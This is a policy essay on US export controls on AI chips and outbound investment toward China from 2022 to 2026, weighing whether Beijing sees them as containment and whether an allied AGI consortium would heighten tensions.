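# Does Beijing Already See US AI Policy as Containment, and Would an Allied AGI Project Change Anything?

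## Background: US restrictions since 2022 and the argument about a joint project

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. It has mainly used export controls, but has also blacklisted Chinese firms and limited American investment. Over the same period, several writers on AI policy have proposed that the US and its allies jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work. In the version considered here, China would not be part of the project at first.

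Some people think a joint AGI project would not make relations with China much worse. They argue that Chinese leaders concluded long ago that the US is trying to contain them. Containment means holding back a rival state's power in general, rather than denying it particular military uses of a technology. Others think the project would be a new kind of escalation and that Beijing would respond accordingly. Both views are based on interpretations of the same four years of American measures. The US has mostly tightened those measures, but it has also withdrawn one, suspended another and reversed its position on a third more than once.

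### Why chips matter and how an export control works

Training a modern AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a very large body of data. Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication, which can be split into pieces that a suitable chip computes at the same time. Developers link thousands of these chips together and call the resulting processing power compute. More compute has fairly reliably produced better models, and running a finished model for users also takes compute. Memory speed matters too, because a fast chip sits idle when data reach it slowly.

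Chips are harder to move across borders than data or algorithms, and few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for the finest circuits. A government with power over those firms can therefore influence how much compute everyone else gets.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls and keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology. Sellers must apply for a licence to send a listed item to a controlled destination, and BIS judges each application under a policy announced in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can make a case for an exception. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each sale on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close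 a trade by changing the review policy without changing the list, as it did in January 2026.

A licence requirement can also depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In September 2025, about 1,100 of the 3,400 names on the list were Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Other requirements depend on how an item will be used, such as in a supercomputer in China. Some also cover goods made abroad with American technology. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under US law because American software or machinery was used to make it, so Washington can stop a Taiwanese firm from selling it to a Chinese one.

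### The chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

BIS announced the first broad package on 7 October 2022. The press release, BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists nine changes, most of which concern chips, supercomputers and chip factories. Sellers now needed a licence to send China advanced computing chips or computers containing them, and to supply a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to equip a factory in China that made any of these:

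- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less
- flash memory with 128 layers or more

Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for factories owned by multinationals were reviewed case by case. Americans could no longer support production at these factories without a licence. The package also widened US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The equipment rules took effect immediately, the limits on Americans on 12 October, and the chip rules on 21 October.

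The chip rule covered only chips that exceeded both a performance limit and a limit on how fast they exchange data with neighbouring chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which kept the performance but had slower links. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the data-speed limit. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (BIS, 2023) explains that a chip was now controlled if it exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", which is performance divided by chip area. The density limit stops designers from avoiding the rule by selling several small chips in place of one large one.

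BIS measures a chip's performance by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers involved. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The limit for China is 4,800.

The 2023 package also closed a route through subsidiaries. Selling controlled chips to a buyer anywhere in the world now required a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and which BIS calls Country Group D:5. BIS also added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List.

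On 2 December 2024, BIS turned to China's capacity to make its own chips. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and, unusually, investment companies. It gave "slowing" China's development of advanced AI as one of two primary objectives, which was franker than anything in the 2022 and 2023 releases.

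### The diffusion rule and the Huawei guidance

In its last week, the Biden administration went much further with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), it exempted 18 allies, continued to bar exports to China and other adversaries, and capped exports to about 120 other countries. The caps were measured in total processing performance (TPP), and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a public dashboard showing each country's remaining allowance. The rule also introduced the first US export controls on model weights, which applied to certain advanced closed models.

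Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule, but most never had to. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The older controls on China stayed in place. Of all the measures, the diffusion rule came closest to dividing the world into an American AI bloc and everyone else, and the administration dropped it because of its effect on third countries, not as a concession to China.

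In the same round of announcements, BIS targeted Huawei with new guidance on Chinese chips. Huawei is a Chinese telecoms and chip company whose Ascend processors are the main domestic substitute for Nvidia's. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), dated 13 May, says that chips this advanced were probably designed with American software or made on machines derived from American technology, so their makers probably needed a US licence at some stage. Unless they had one, the chips are the product of a violation, and US law forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance or use an item knowing of such a violation. BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips it presumes involve a violation, and allowed companies to obtain one only to test it.

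The guidance says that using the chips "risks violating" US controls. Commerce's first public statement was blunter and referred to use "anywhere in the world", words that it later removed. The Japan Times reported the change alongside Beijing's complaint that the warning had undermined trade talks in Geneva. Under the legal theory behind both versions, even a Chinese company that runs a Chinese chip in China could violate US controls.

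### H20 and H200: the reversals

After October 2023 Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which stopped sales. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and by August it was discussing with Nvidia a deal in which the company would pay it 15% of the proceeds.

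In December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing on social media that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025) reports that the approval came with a 25% fee and excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's newer line, and Rubin, the one after it. BIS then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review in a rule published on 15 January 2026 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips, and the 25% fee took the form of a tariff on chips that passed through the US on their way.

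Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing restricted imports of the chip to push Chinese companies towards domestic processors, and Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason. The H200 is therefore not currently on sale in China, although the US government permits it.

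### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

BIS kept adding organisations to the Entity List throughout this period. Its *Updates to Prior Controls on Advanced Semiconductors Provide Additional Safeguards and Guidance* records that in January 2025 it published a rule on chip foundries together with new listings in China and Singapore. That month it also listed Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer of language models, and in March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several subsidiaries of Inspur, a server maker. The Zhipu and Academy listings extended the blacklist from chipmakers to AI model developers.

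A listing used to apply only to the organisation it named. Legally separate subsidiaries could keep buying, and BIS had to act against each one individually. The affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another, along with that company's own subsidiaries. Control without ownership does not count. Reuters called the rule the first major expansion of the list's application since 1997, and reported an estimate by Kharon, a research firm, that it could cover thousands of subsidiaries worldwide.

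The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November under the trade truce of October 2025, in which each side suspended some tariffs and export restrictions. In exchange, Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earths, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The law firm Dechert notes in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, so it takes effect again automatically whenever the suspension lapses.

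### The outbound investment rules

Export controls cover goods and know-how, but not investment or the contacts and management advice that tend to come with it. In an August 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Treasury to fill that gap, and the Treasury's final rule has applied since 2 January 2025. The rule bans some American investments in Chinese firms (including those in Hong Kong and Macau) that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to report others.

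For AI, the rule bans investment in a firm that develops systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. It also bans investment in a firm that develops any system, whatever its purpose, trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, the investor must notify the Treasury. These computing thresholds are unusual among the American measures because they cover general-purpose AI with no apparent military customer.

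Congress wrote the programme into law in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence act that the president signed on 18 December 2025. The Act extends the programme's coverage to hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and to countries such as Russia and Iran. Repealing the statute would require another act of Congress, whereas a president could have revoked the executive order alone.

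### The remote-access rule of November 2026

From 2023 a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best American chips, even through a foreign subsidiary, but it could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, since only the results cross a border.

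BIS ended that with the remote-access rule, which it released on 16 November 2026 and which took effect on publication three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the US if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from China and the other D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is 758 H100s or H200s, or five racks of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The threshold leaves room for ordinary business use and modest research, but not for training a large model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which at about 15,800 TPP each come to about 32 million TPP.

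"Knowledge" in the rule includes awareness of a high probability. Suppliers must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns them, and if a centre declines to answer, the supplier is presumed to know. The rule also covers chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a centre that later starts to sell restricted access needs BIS's authorisation, and one that was already selling it must get a licence within 90 days. Separately, advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the end user is American. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the licence requirement for remote access also applies when the access is used to train or supply models for Chinese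 companies.

The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, and computing that serves only a commercial recommendation system, of the kind online shops and social media use, can qualify for an exclusion.

BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited most of this. Few of the companies involved probably understood it that way, and the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had lobbied Congress for a new statute, apparently on the premise that it lacked the power. The announcement also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd phrase that WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split inside the government. That possible split makes it harder to infer a single American purpose from these measures. China's foreign ministry, which according to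 NDTV Profit promised "necessary steps" in response, did not allow for this possibility.

*Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in The Indian Express, reports which chips remain off limits as of December 2026.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and equipment rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 | In force as amended; Blackwell and Rubin barred, H20 and H200 open to vetted buyers | The Indian Express |
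| Diffusion rule | Off the books since November 2026, when the remote-access rule formally rescinded it | National Law Review |
| Huawei Ascend guidance | An interpretation of a general prohibition that is still law | BIS |
| Affiliates rule | Suspended through 10 January 2027, the date on which the extended truce also runs out | Dechert |
| Outbound investment rules | Treasury rule in force; deadline for regulations under the new Act falls in March 2027 | The rule and the Act |
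| Remote-access rule | In force; existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence | Jones Day |

### The consortium and the argument about it

An allied AGI consortium would be a formal project in which the US and allied states jointly develop AGI. Its members would sign an agreement, contribute money, chips, electricity and researchers, and guard the model weights together. They would also agree in advance on who controls the result and who may use it. Some proposals borrow their structure from Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964. China would not be a member at the start, though the founders could leave open a way for it to join later. No such project exists. Pax Silica, the US-led coalition launched in December 2025, deals with AI supply chains, but it is not binding on its members and does not build models.

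The low-provocation argument holds that founding a consortium would add little to Beijing's hostility. It has four premises:

1. Chinese leaders believe that US AI policy aims at containment.
2. They hold this belief so firmly that one more hostile act barely moves it.
3. Beijing's response follows from the belief and not from what each act does.
4. A consortium would be one more act of the same kind.

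The argument is meant to show that the marginal provocation is small, meaning the additional hostile response beyond what earlier acts would have caused anyway. By premise 3, the hostility of the response, *R*, depends only on the strength of the belief, *b*, so *R* = *f*(*b*). The consortium is one of the acts (premise 4) that raise *b* by only a tiny amount *ε* (premise 2). The marginal provocation is then *f*(*b* + *ε*) − *f*(*b*), which is close to zero as long as *f* does not rise sharply near *b*. If Beijing were already close to taking some drastic step, even a very small increase in *b* could be enough to trigger it.

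Premise 1 gives the argument most of its intuitive appeal but gives its conclusion little support. A person convinced that his neighbour hates him will still react differently to a rifle on the porch than to a higher fence. Premises 2 to 4 rule out a similar difference in Beijing's reaction, and people who reason straight from "they already think we're containing them" to "so it won't matter" skip all three.

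The four-premise argument is a reconstruction. Nobody appears to have published it in this form, though parts of it are in circulation. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a coalition of democracies should develop superintelligence (AI far beyond the human level), and he expected an all-out Chinese effort in any case. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that an "entente" of democracies secure a clear lead in AI and use it to win over other countries. Neither claims that Beijing would be indifferent. But both recommend something like a consortium, and their case is much easier to accept if a consortium would provoke Beijing only slightly more than existing US policy does.

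The escalation argument has clearer advocates. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, and that an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI would invite hostile countermeasures. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that if superintelligence would confer overwhelming power, a race towards it raises the danger of war between the great powers. Both works mainly concern a national American project, and whether including allies would increase or reduce these risks is a further question.

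The escalation argument requires rejecting premise 2, 3 or 4, and it takes a different form depending on which. Someone who rejects premise 2 thinks that Beijing's belief in containment can still change, perhaps in both directions, so the harm from a consortium includes preventing any softening that would otherwise have occurred. Someone who rejects premise 3 thinks that Beijing reacts to what an act does to it. The exchange of the affiliates rule for rare earths fits this view, since it at least looks like a bargain over particular measures. The case against premise 4 rests on the difference between withholding technology and building it. A ban on Blackwell chips leaves China with worse chips, whereas a successful consortium might give its members a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that they could impose terms on every rival.

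Advocates of the escalation argument can accept premise 1, because a government that already suspects containment will assume the worst about a joint project that excludes it.

The low-provocation argument needs all four premises, but showing that one is false would not show that Beijing would respond strongly. If premise 3 is false and Beijing does respond to effects, a newly founded consortium might still provoke it less than the remote-access rule did, because founding one takes no chips away from Chinese companies. The added provocation also depends on what would happen without a consortium. In that case, the suspended affiliates rule may well return, the chip controls may tighten again, and American companies will go on trying to build AGI by themselves.

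## What "containment" means and which US measures fit it

The term goes back to *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, an article that the American diplomat George Kennan published in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1947 under the pseudonym X. Kennan (1947) argued that the Soviet leadership pushed outwards wherever it could, but was in no hurry and would back off when it met superior force. He therefore wanted the US to pursue a "patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies", with counter-force wherever Moscow applied pressure. Containment in this sense didn't require the US to make the Soviet Union poorer or keep its technology backward.

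The same article also sets a more ambitious goal, to encourage "the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". Kennan thought the US could do this by increasing the strain on Soviet rule, partly by running its own affairs well enough to make communism look pointless. According to Carpenter, in *Excerpt from "American Diplomacy"*, Kennan had political measures such as the Marshall Plan in mind, but readers thought he was calling for a military policy. Kennan later accepted the blame, admitting that his writing "was at best ambiguous".

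The word is no clearer today. People use it for at least four aims:

- military denial: keeping particular technologies from a rival's armed forces and intelligence services
- keeping a lead: staying ahead of the rival in a technology, by moving faster or by holding the rival back
- economic slowdown: making the rival's whole economy grow more slowly than it would have
- regime change: weakening the rival's government until it falls or changes character

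If containment means holding back a rival's power in general, it covers economic slowdown and regime change but not military denial. Keeping a lead is harder to classify. Outspending a rival on research isn't containment, but cutting off its supplies holds it back in at least one field. How close that comes to containment depends on how much of the rival's future power comes from that field. Jet engines might account for some of it, but many supporters of the controls think AI will account for most of it. On that view, keeping a lead in AI by cutting off supplies comes very close to containment, even if nobody intends to hurt the Chinese economy.

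### The Chinese terms

English translations of Chinese complaints tend to run together three words, which Xi Jinping combined in a well-known accusation in March 2023.

*Èzhì* (遏制), usually translated as "containment", means to check or restrain. It is the standard mainland translation of Kennan's term, but Chinese newspapers also use it for curbing inflation or an epidemic, so it doesn't always carry the Cold War associations of the English word. When applied to the US, it is an accusation that Washington is trying to stop China's rise. *Wéidǔ* (围堵), "encirclement", means to surround and block. It is used to accuse the US of recruiting China's neighbours and other allies against it, through military pacts or joint export controls. *Dǎyā* (打压), "suppression", literally means to hit and press down. Chinese officials use it for actions against particular targets, such as the sanctions on Huawei,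 and it suggests a strong party bullying a weaker one.

US denials are mostly about *èzhì* (containment), the charge that the US wants to stop China's rise. An official who denies that hasn't denied blacklisting Chinese companies, which the US does openly, or persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Beijing can therefore treat the other two of its three accusations as established facts and dispute only the motive. An allied AGI consortium that excluded China would look like *wéidǔ* (encirclement) whatever its founders intended.

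### What American officials say they want

Three weeks before the chip rules of October 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind them. The US had used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the US "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He added that the export controls on Russia had shown that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries" and gradually weaken their forces. He was talking about a country at war, but Chinese officials reading the speech a month later had some reason to think that the point also applied to China.

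The speech is the clearest official statement that the US aims to keep a lead. A lead that should be "as large as possible" has no natural stopping point, since any Chinese advance, even a purely civilian one, reduces it.

Later statements were narrower. On 26 October 2022, Biden told military leaders he wanted "stiff competition" with China that need not become conflict (The Washington Times, 2022). Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in everything else. He rejected Beijing's phrase "technology blockade", said the controls covered only technology that could tilt the military balance, and pointed out that trade between the two countries had set a record the year before. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary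 Janet Yellen had denied that the US was trying to stifle China's economic modernisation. In Hanoi that September, Biden said he didn't want to contain China.

The regulations also used the language of military denial, but added a human rights objective. BIS (2023) said its October 2023 rules aimed to restrict the ability of countries of concern to modernise their militaries and to degrade their ability to violate human rights. The human rights objective isn't regime change, but it does concern how the Chinese government rules at home, which Beijing treats as its own business. In a later revision of the rules, BIS called the chips "critical for military advantage". By December 2024 it was openly listing slowing China's advanced AI among its goals.

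Sullivan returned to the subject in October 2024. He said that going back to the Cold War pattern of almost no trade between rivals would be a mistake, and that the yard was still small. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, listed four questions that officials asked about a possible control:

1. Is the technology, or will it become, foundational to national security?
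2. Does the US have a distinct advantage in it that competitors are working hardest to close, or is the US itself behind and open to coercion?
3. Could competitors quickly find a substitute?
4. How broad a coalition would support the control?

Only the first question is directly about security. The second picks out the technologies in which China is trying hardest to catch up, which makes sense for keeping a lead but has little to do with denying China military capabilities. None of them concerns the harm a control would do to Chinese civilians. Still, a government that wanted to slow China's economy would be unlikely to have chosen this list, because it would have had no reason to limit itself to sensitive technologies. Some critics wanted the administration to go further. In Brookings's collection of responses to the 2023 speech, Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass complained that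 the administration was refusing to decouple the two economies.

The second Trump administration says less about limits and more about winning. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a Hudson Institute fellow, summarises its stated policy. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and pressing allies to do the same. In November 2025, President Trump said that China should not get Nvidia's most advanced chips. But the administration also wants American technology to dominate world markets, sometimes including China's. While he was the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks questioned whether an absolute lead was worth pursuing, since it gave Chinese companies a strong incentive to replace American products.

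Both goals appear in the announcement of the remote-access rule. BIS (2026) wrote that the US was committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of its technology while preventing uses that threaten national security. The rule is more specific about the threat. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its aim of undermining the ability of companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the administration now uses for advanced AI in general, not only for AI far beyond the human level.) The stated concern is training by these companies, whether or not they have military ties.

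I have found no official statement under either president that makes economic slowdown or regime change an aim of the chip controls.

### Three hard cases

Selling China older chips while withholding the newest ones is hard to explain as military denial. The Chinese armed forces could use the H200, one of the older chips, which Feith calls far better than anything China can make at scale. Washington licenses sales only to vetted buyers, but vetting helps only if those buyers don't share their chips. The policy is even harder to explain as an attempt to slow China's economy, because Chinese companies need these chips to run AI services for ordinary customers.

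Keeping a lead explains the policy much better. When Trump approved the H200 for sale to China, it was more than 18 months behind the best available chip, so he had in effect brought back the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. There was also a second rationale. According to Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Sacks and others wanted to sell China less advanced chips to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. If that works, Chinese chipmakers lose customers and China remains dependent on a supplier that can cut it off. Even relaxing the controls can therefore look like containment to Beijing if it thinks Washington wants to keep China dependent. Cao and Ji (2026), in *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice*, report that Beijing opened a security investigation into the H20, which amounted to an import ban, and at first kept out the H200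 as well.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries. It applies based on where a company is headquartered, so a maker of cancer drugs faces the same limit as a weapons designer. Defenders can reply that data centre operators usually can't tell what their customers are computing, so a rule based on use would be impossible to enforce. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as military denial, but the rule's stated purpose is to stop the training of advanced models, which points more directly to keeping a lead.

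The exceptions are more informative. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These systems are worth a great deal to China's largest internet companies, and a government trying to slow China's economy would have started with them. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the US, although Feith had complained to the Senate that Chinese companies were renting compute in Virginia. That gap may reflect the limits of export law more than anyone's intentions. But the rule does affect ordinary commerce, even if that isn't its purpose. Its limit of about 750 H100s applies to running models as well as training them, so a Chinese company with millions of AI users abroad would soon reach it.

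The January 2025 caps limited chip purchases by about 120 countries other than China, including India, Israel and Switzerland. One reason for the caps was to stop chips from leaking to China. But if leaks had been the only concern, the US could have checked buyers and let those that passed buy as many chips as they liked. Capping those buyers too makes sense only if the US also wanted to keep the largest AI clusters at home or in its 18 closest allies. That would preserve a lead over nearly every country, including Switzerland, which few would say Washington was trying to contain. The caps changed little directly for China, which the US already barred from buying these chips, but sorting countries into tiers looked more like *wéidǔ* than any other American measure did.

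Later changes to the controls don't suggest a steady plan. Feith argues that when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, it apparently opened a gap that allowed Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore to buy servers full of Blackwell chips. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. The November rule abolished the tiers but still burdens friendly countries, so the countries a control hurts are evidently a poor guide to which country it targets. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that chip designers in Israel cannot become "authorized" under the new rule, and that some face immediate disruption.

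### The security case and the size of the yard

The best argument for broad controls is that nobody can separate the military uses of advanced AI chips from the civilian ones. The same cluster can train a customer service assistant or a system that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Feith cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning about cyberattacks, and Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in a single night in 2025 to show what precise, data-driven targeting can do. He also cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities with close military ties, both already on the Entity List, bought servers made by the American company Super Micro.

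If this is right, even a narrow aim requires a broad control, so a control's breadth doesn't show that its aim is containment.

The controls also seem to deny China something important. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the US in 2026. He also cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. The range is very wide, but few people would take such risks for chips they could easily replace. Feith also argues that China's drive for self-reliance began long before the controls, so lifting them wouldn't end it.

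But Feith's aim is to keep a commercial lead as well as a military one. He wants to deny China what it needs "to overtake us", and he worries that Chinese companies with American chips would build better cloud services and sell them to other countries.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks that US restrictions outgrew their purpose almost from the start. Sullivan had promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies, but he had also called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative. Triolo argues that together these fields cover entire supply chains, from semiconductors and medicines to batteries and wind turbines. The US also never settled what counted as "advanced". The 2022 rules set the threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. Officials then changed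 the limits for AI chips twice in under three years to keep up with Nvidia's redesigns.

Triolo is most persuasive on memory chips. BIS put the Chinese memory maker YMTC on the Entity List partly because it might supply Huawei. Triolo objects that the products were for consumer devices such as smartphones, which nobody had identified as a threat. He also points out that China's AI plans focus on spreading the technology through the economy, with a target of 90% integration by 2030. Beijing will see controls on the chips needed for this as a way to slow China's economic development.

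Some of these measures have a good defence. A factory equipped for 14-nanometre chips can be pushed further, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC later made 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced lithography machines, so a limit set at the frontier would have come too late. The limits for AI chips may have kept changing only because Nvidia's engineers moved faster than the regulators. The memory controls are harder to defend in this way, and so is the May 2025 guidance that treats Huawei's own AI chips as products of a violation even inside China. Of all the American measures, these two come closest to holding China back as an end in itself.

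Triolo goes further and claims that US officials see a race to superintelligence whose winner could force regime change on the loser. The only person he names in support is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. This is thin evidence for an official aim, though a reader in Beijing may not care much whether the view comes from a company or the government.

On the whole, keeping a lead in AI and chips fits the American record best. Military denial is a real motive but explains too few of the measures, while an aim of slowing China's economy would imply tougher measures than the US has taken. A government set on that aim would not have suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for rare earths, or let new Entity List additions fall towards their lowest level in a decade, as Feith says they were doing in mid-2026. The comparison with the Soviet Union also fails on trade. CSIS's *The Limits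 of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that American trade with the Soviets consisted largely of grain exports, whereas American and Chinese supply chains are so intertwined that it is often hard to say where one country's part ends.

### Whether it is containment and whether Beijing thinks so

None of this settles what Chinese leaders believe. They could see US policy as containment even if American aims and actions don't amount to it. Premise 1 of the low-provocation argument concerns only their belief, so someone who thinks that US policy isn't containment can still accept the premise.

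A mistaken belief of this kind wouldn't require Chinese leaders to be irrational. Let *C* be the hypothesis that Washington wants to contain China, *L* the hypothesis that it only wants to keep a lead in AI, and *M* a new American measure. After seeing *M*, a careful observer should update by Bayes' rule:

P(*C* | *M*) / P(*L* | *M*) = [P(*C*) / P(*L*)] × [P(*M* | *C*) / P(*M* | *L*)]

Suppose an official in Beijing considers only two explanations for US policy, containment and lead-keeping, and thinks containment is four times as likely. He thinks a government pursuing containment would issue the remote-access rule with probability 0.9, and one trying to keep its lead would do so with probability 0.75. Once the rule is issued, the odds become 4 × 0.9/0.75 = 4.8, so his confidence in containment rises from 80% to about 83%. The numbers are invented, but they show how little the rule helps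 him distinguish between the two explanations. Nearly all of his confidence comes from his earlier beliefs, which may rest on Taiwan, Huawei or a general theory of how great powers behave.

American denials don't help him much either, because a government that did want containment would probably deny it too. He should learn more from actions that a containing government would be unlikely to take, but the "addicted" remark shows how easily a hostile explanation can cancel their effect. Observers in Beijing also have different prior beliefs. Triolo writes that the controls strengthen hardliners who already want to decouple from the US, which implies that others still need convincing.

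The founders of a consortium would face the same problem. Even if they sincerely wanted only to build AGI safely and stay ahead, Beijing could still respond as if they had set out to contain China.

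## Whether Chinese leaders believe they are being contained

Chinese officials constantly accuse the US of containment, but these accusations don't by themselves confirm Premise 1 of the low-provocation argument, because officials would have reasons to make them even if they didn't believe them. The accusations rally people at home and give Chinese negotiators something to complain about. Officials' actions are better evidence. Taken together, their words and actions make it very likely that Xi Jinping and the people around him think the US wants to hold China back. It is much harder to tell how certain they are, or whether they think every American measure on AI has that purpose.

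### Xi Jinping and Qin Gang in March 2023

On 6 March 2023, Xi spoke to business delegates at the annual session of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government. He said that Western countries led by the US had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression against us" in the five years since the party congress of October 2017, according to the Chinese readout in China Daily's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023). *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023), the source of this translation, notes that Xi had generally avoided criticising the US directly in public.

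Xi's charge was much broader than premise 1. The readout mentions neither AI nor chips, and he blamed the West as a whole for conduct that began years before the chip rules. The sentence supports premise 1 only if a general belief about American intentions extends to AI policy, which is a reasonable assumption but not one Xi stated.

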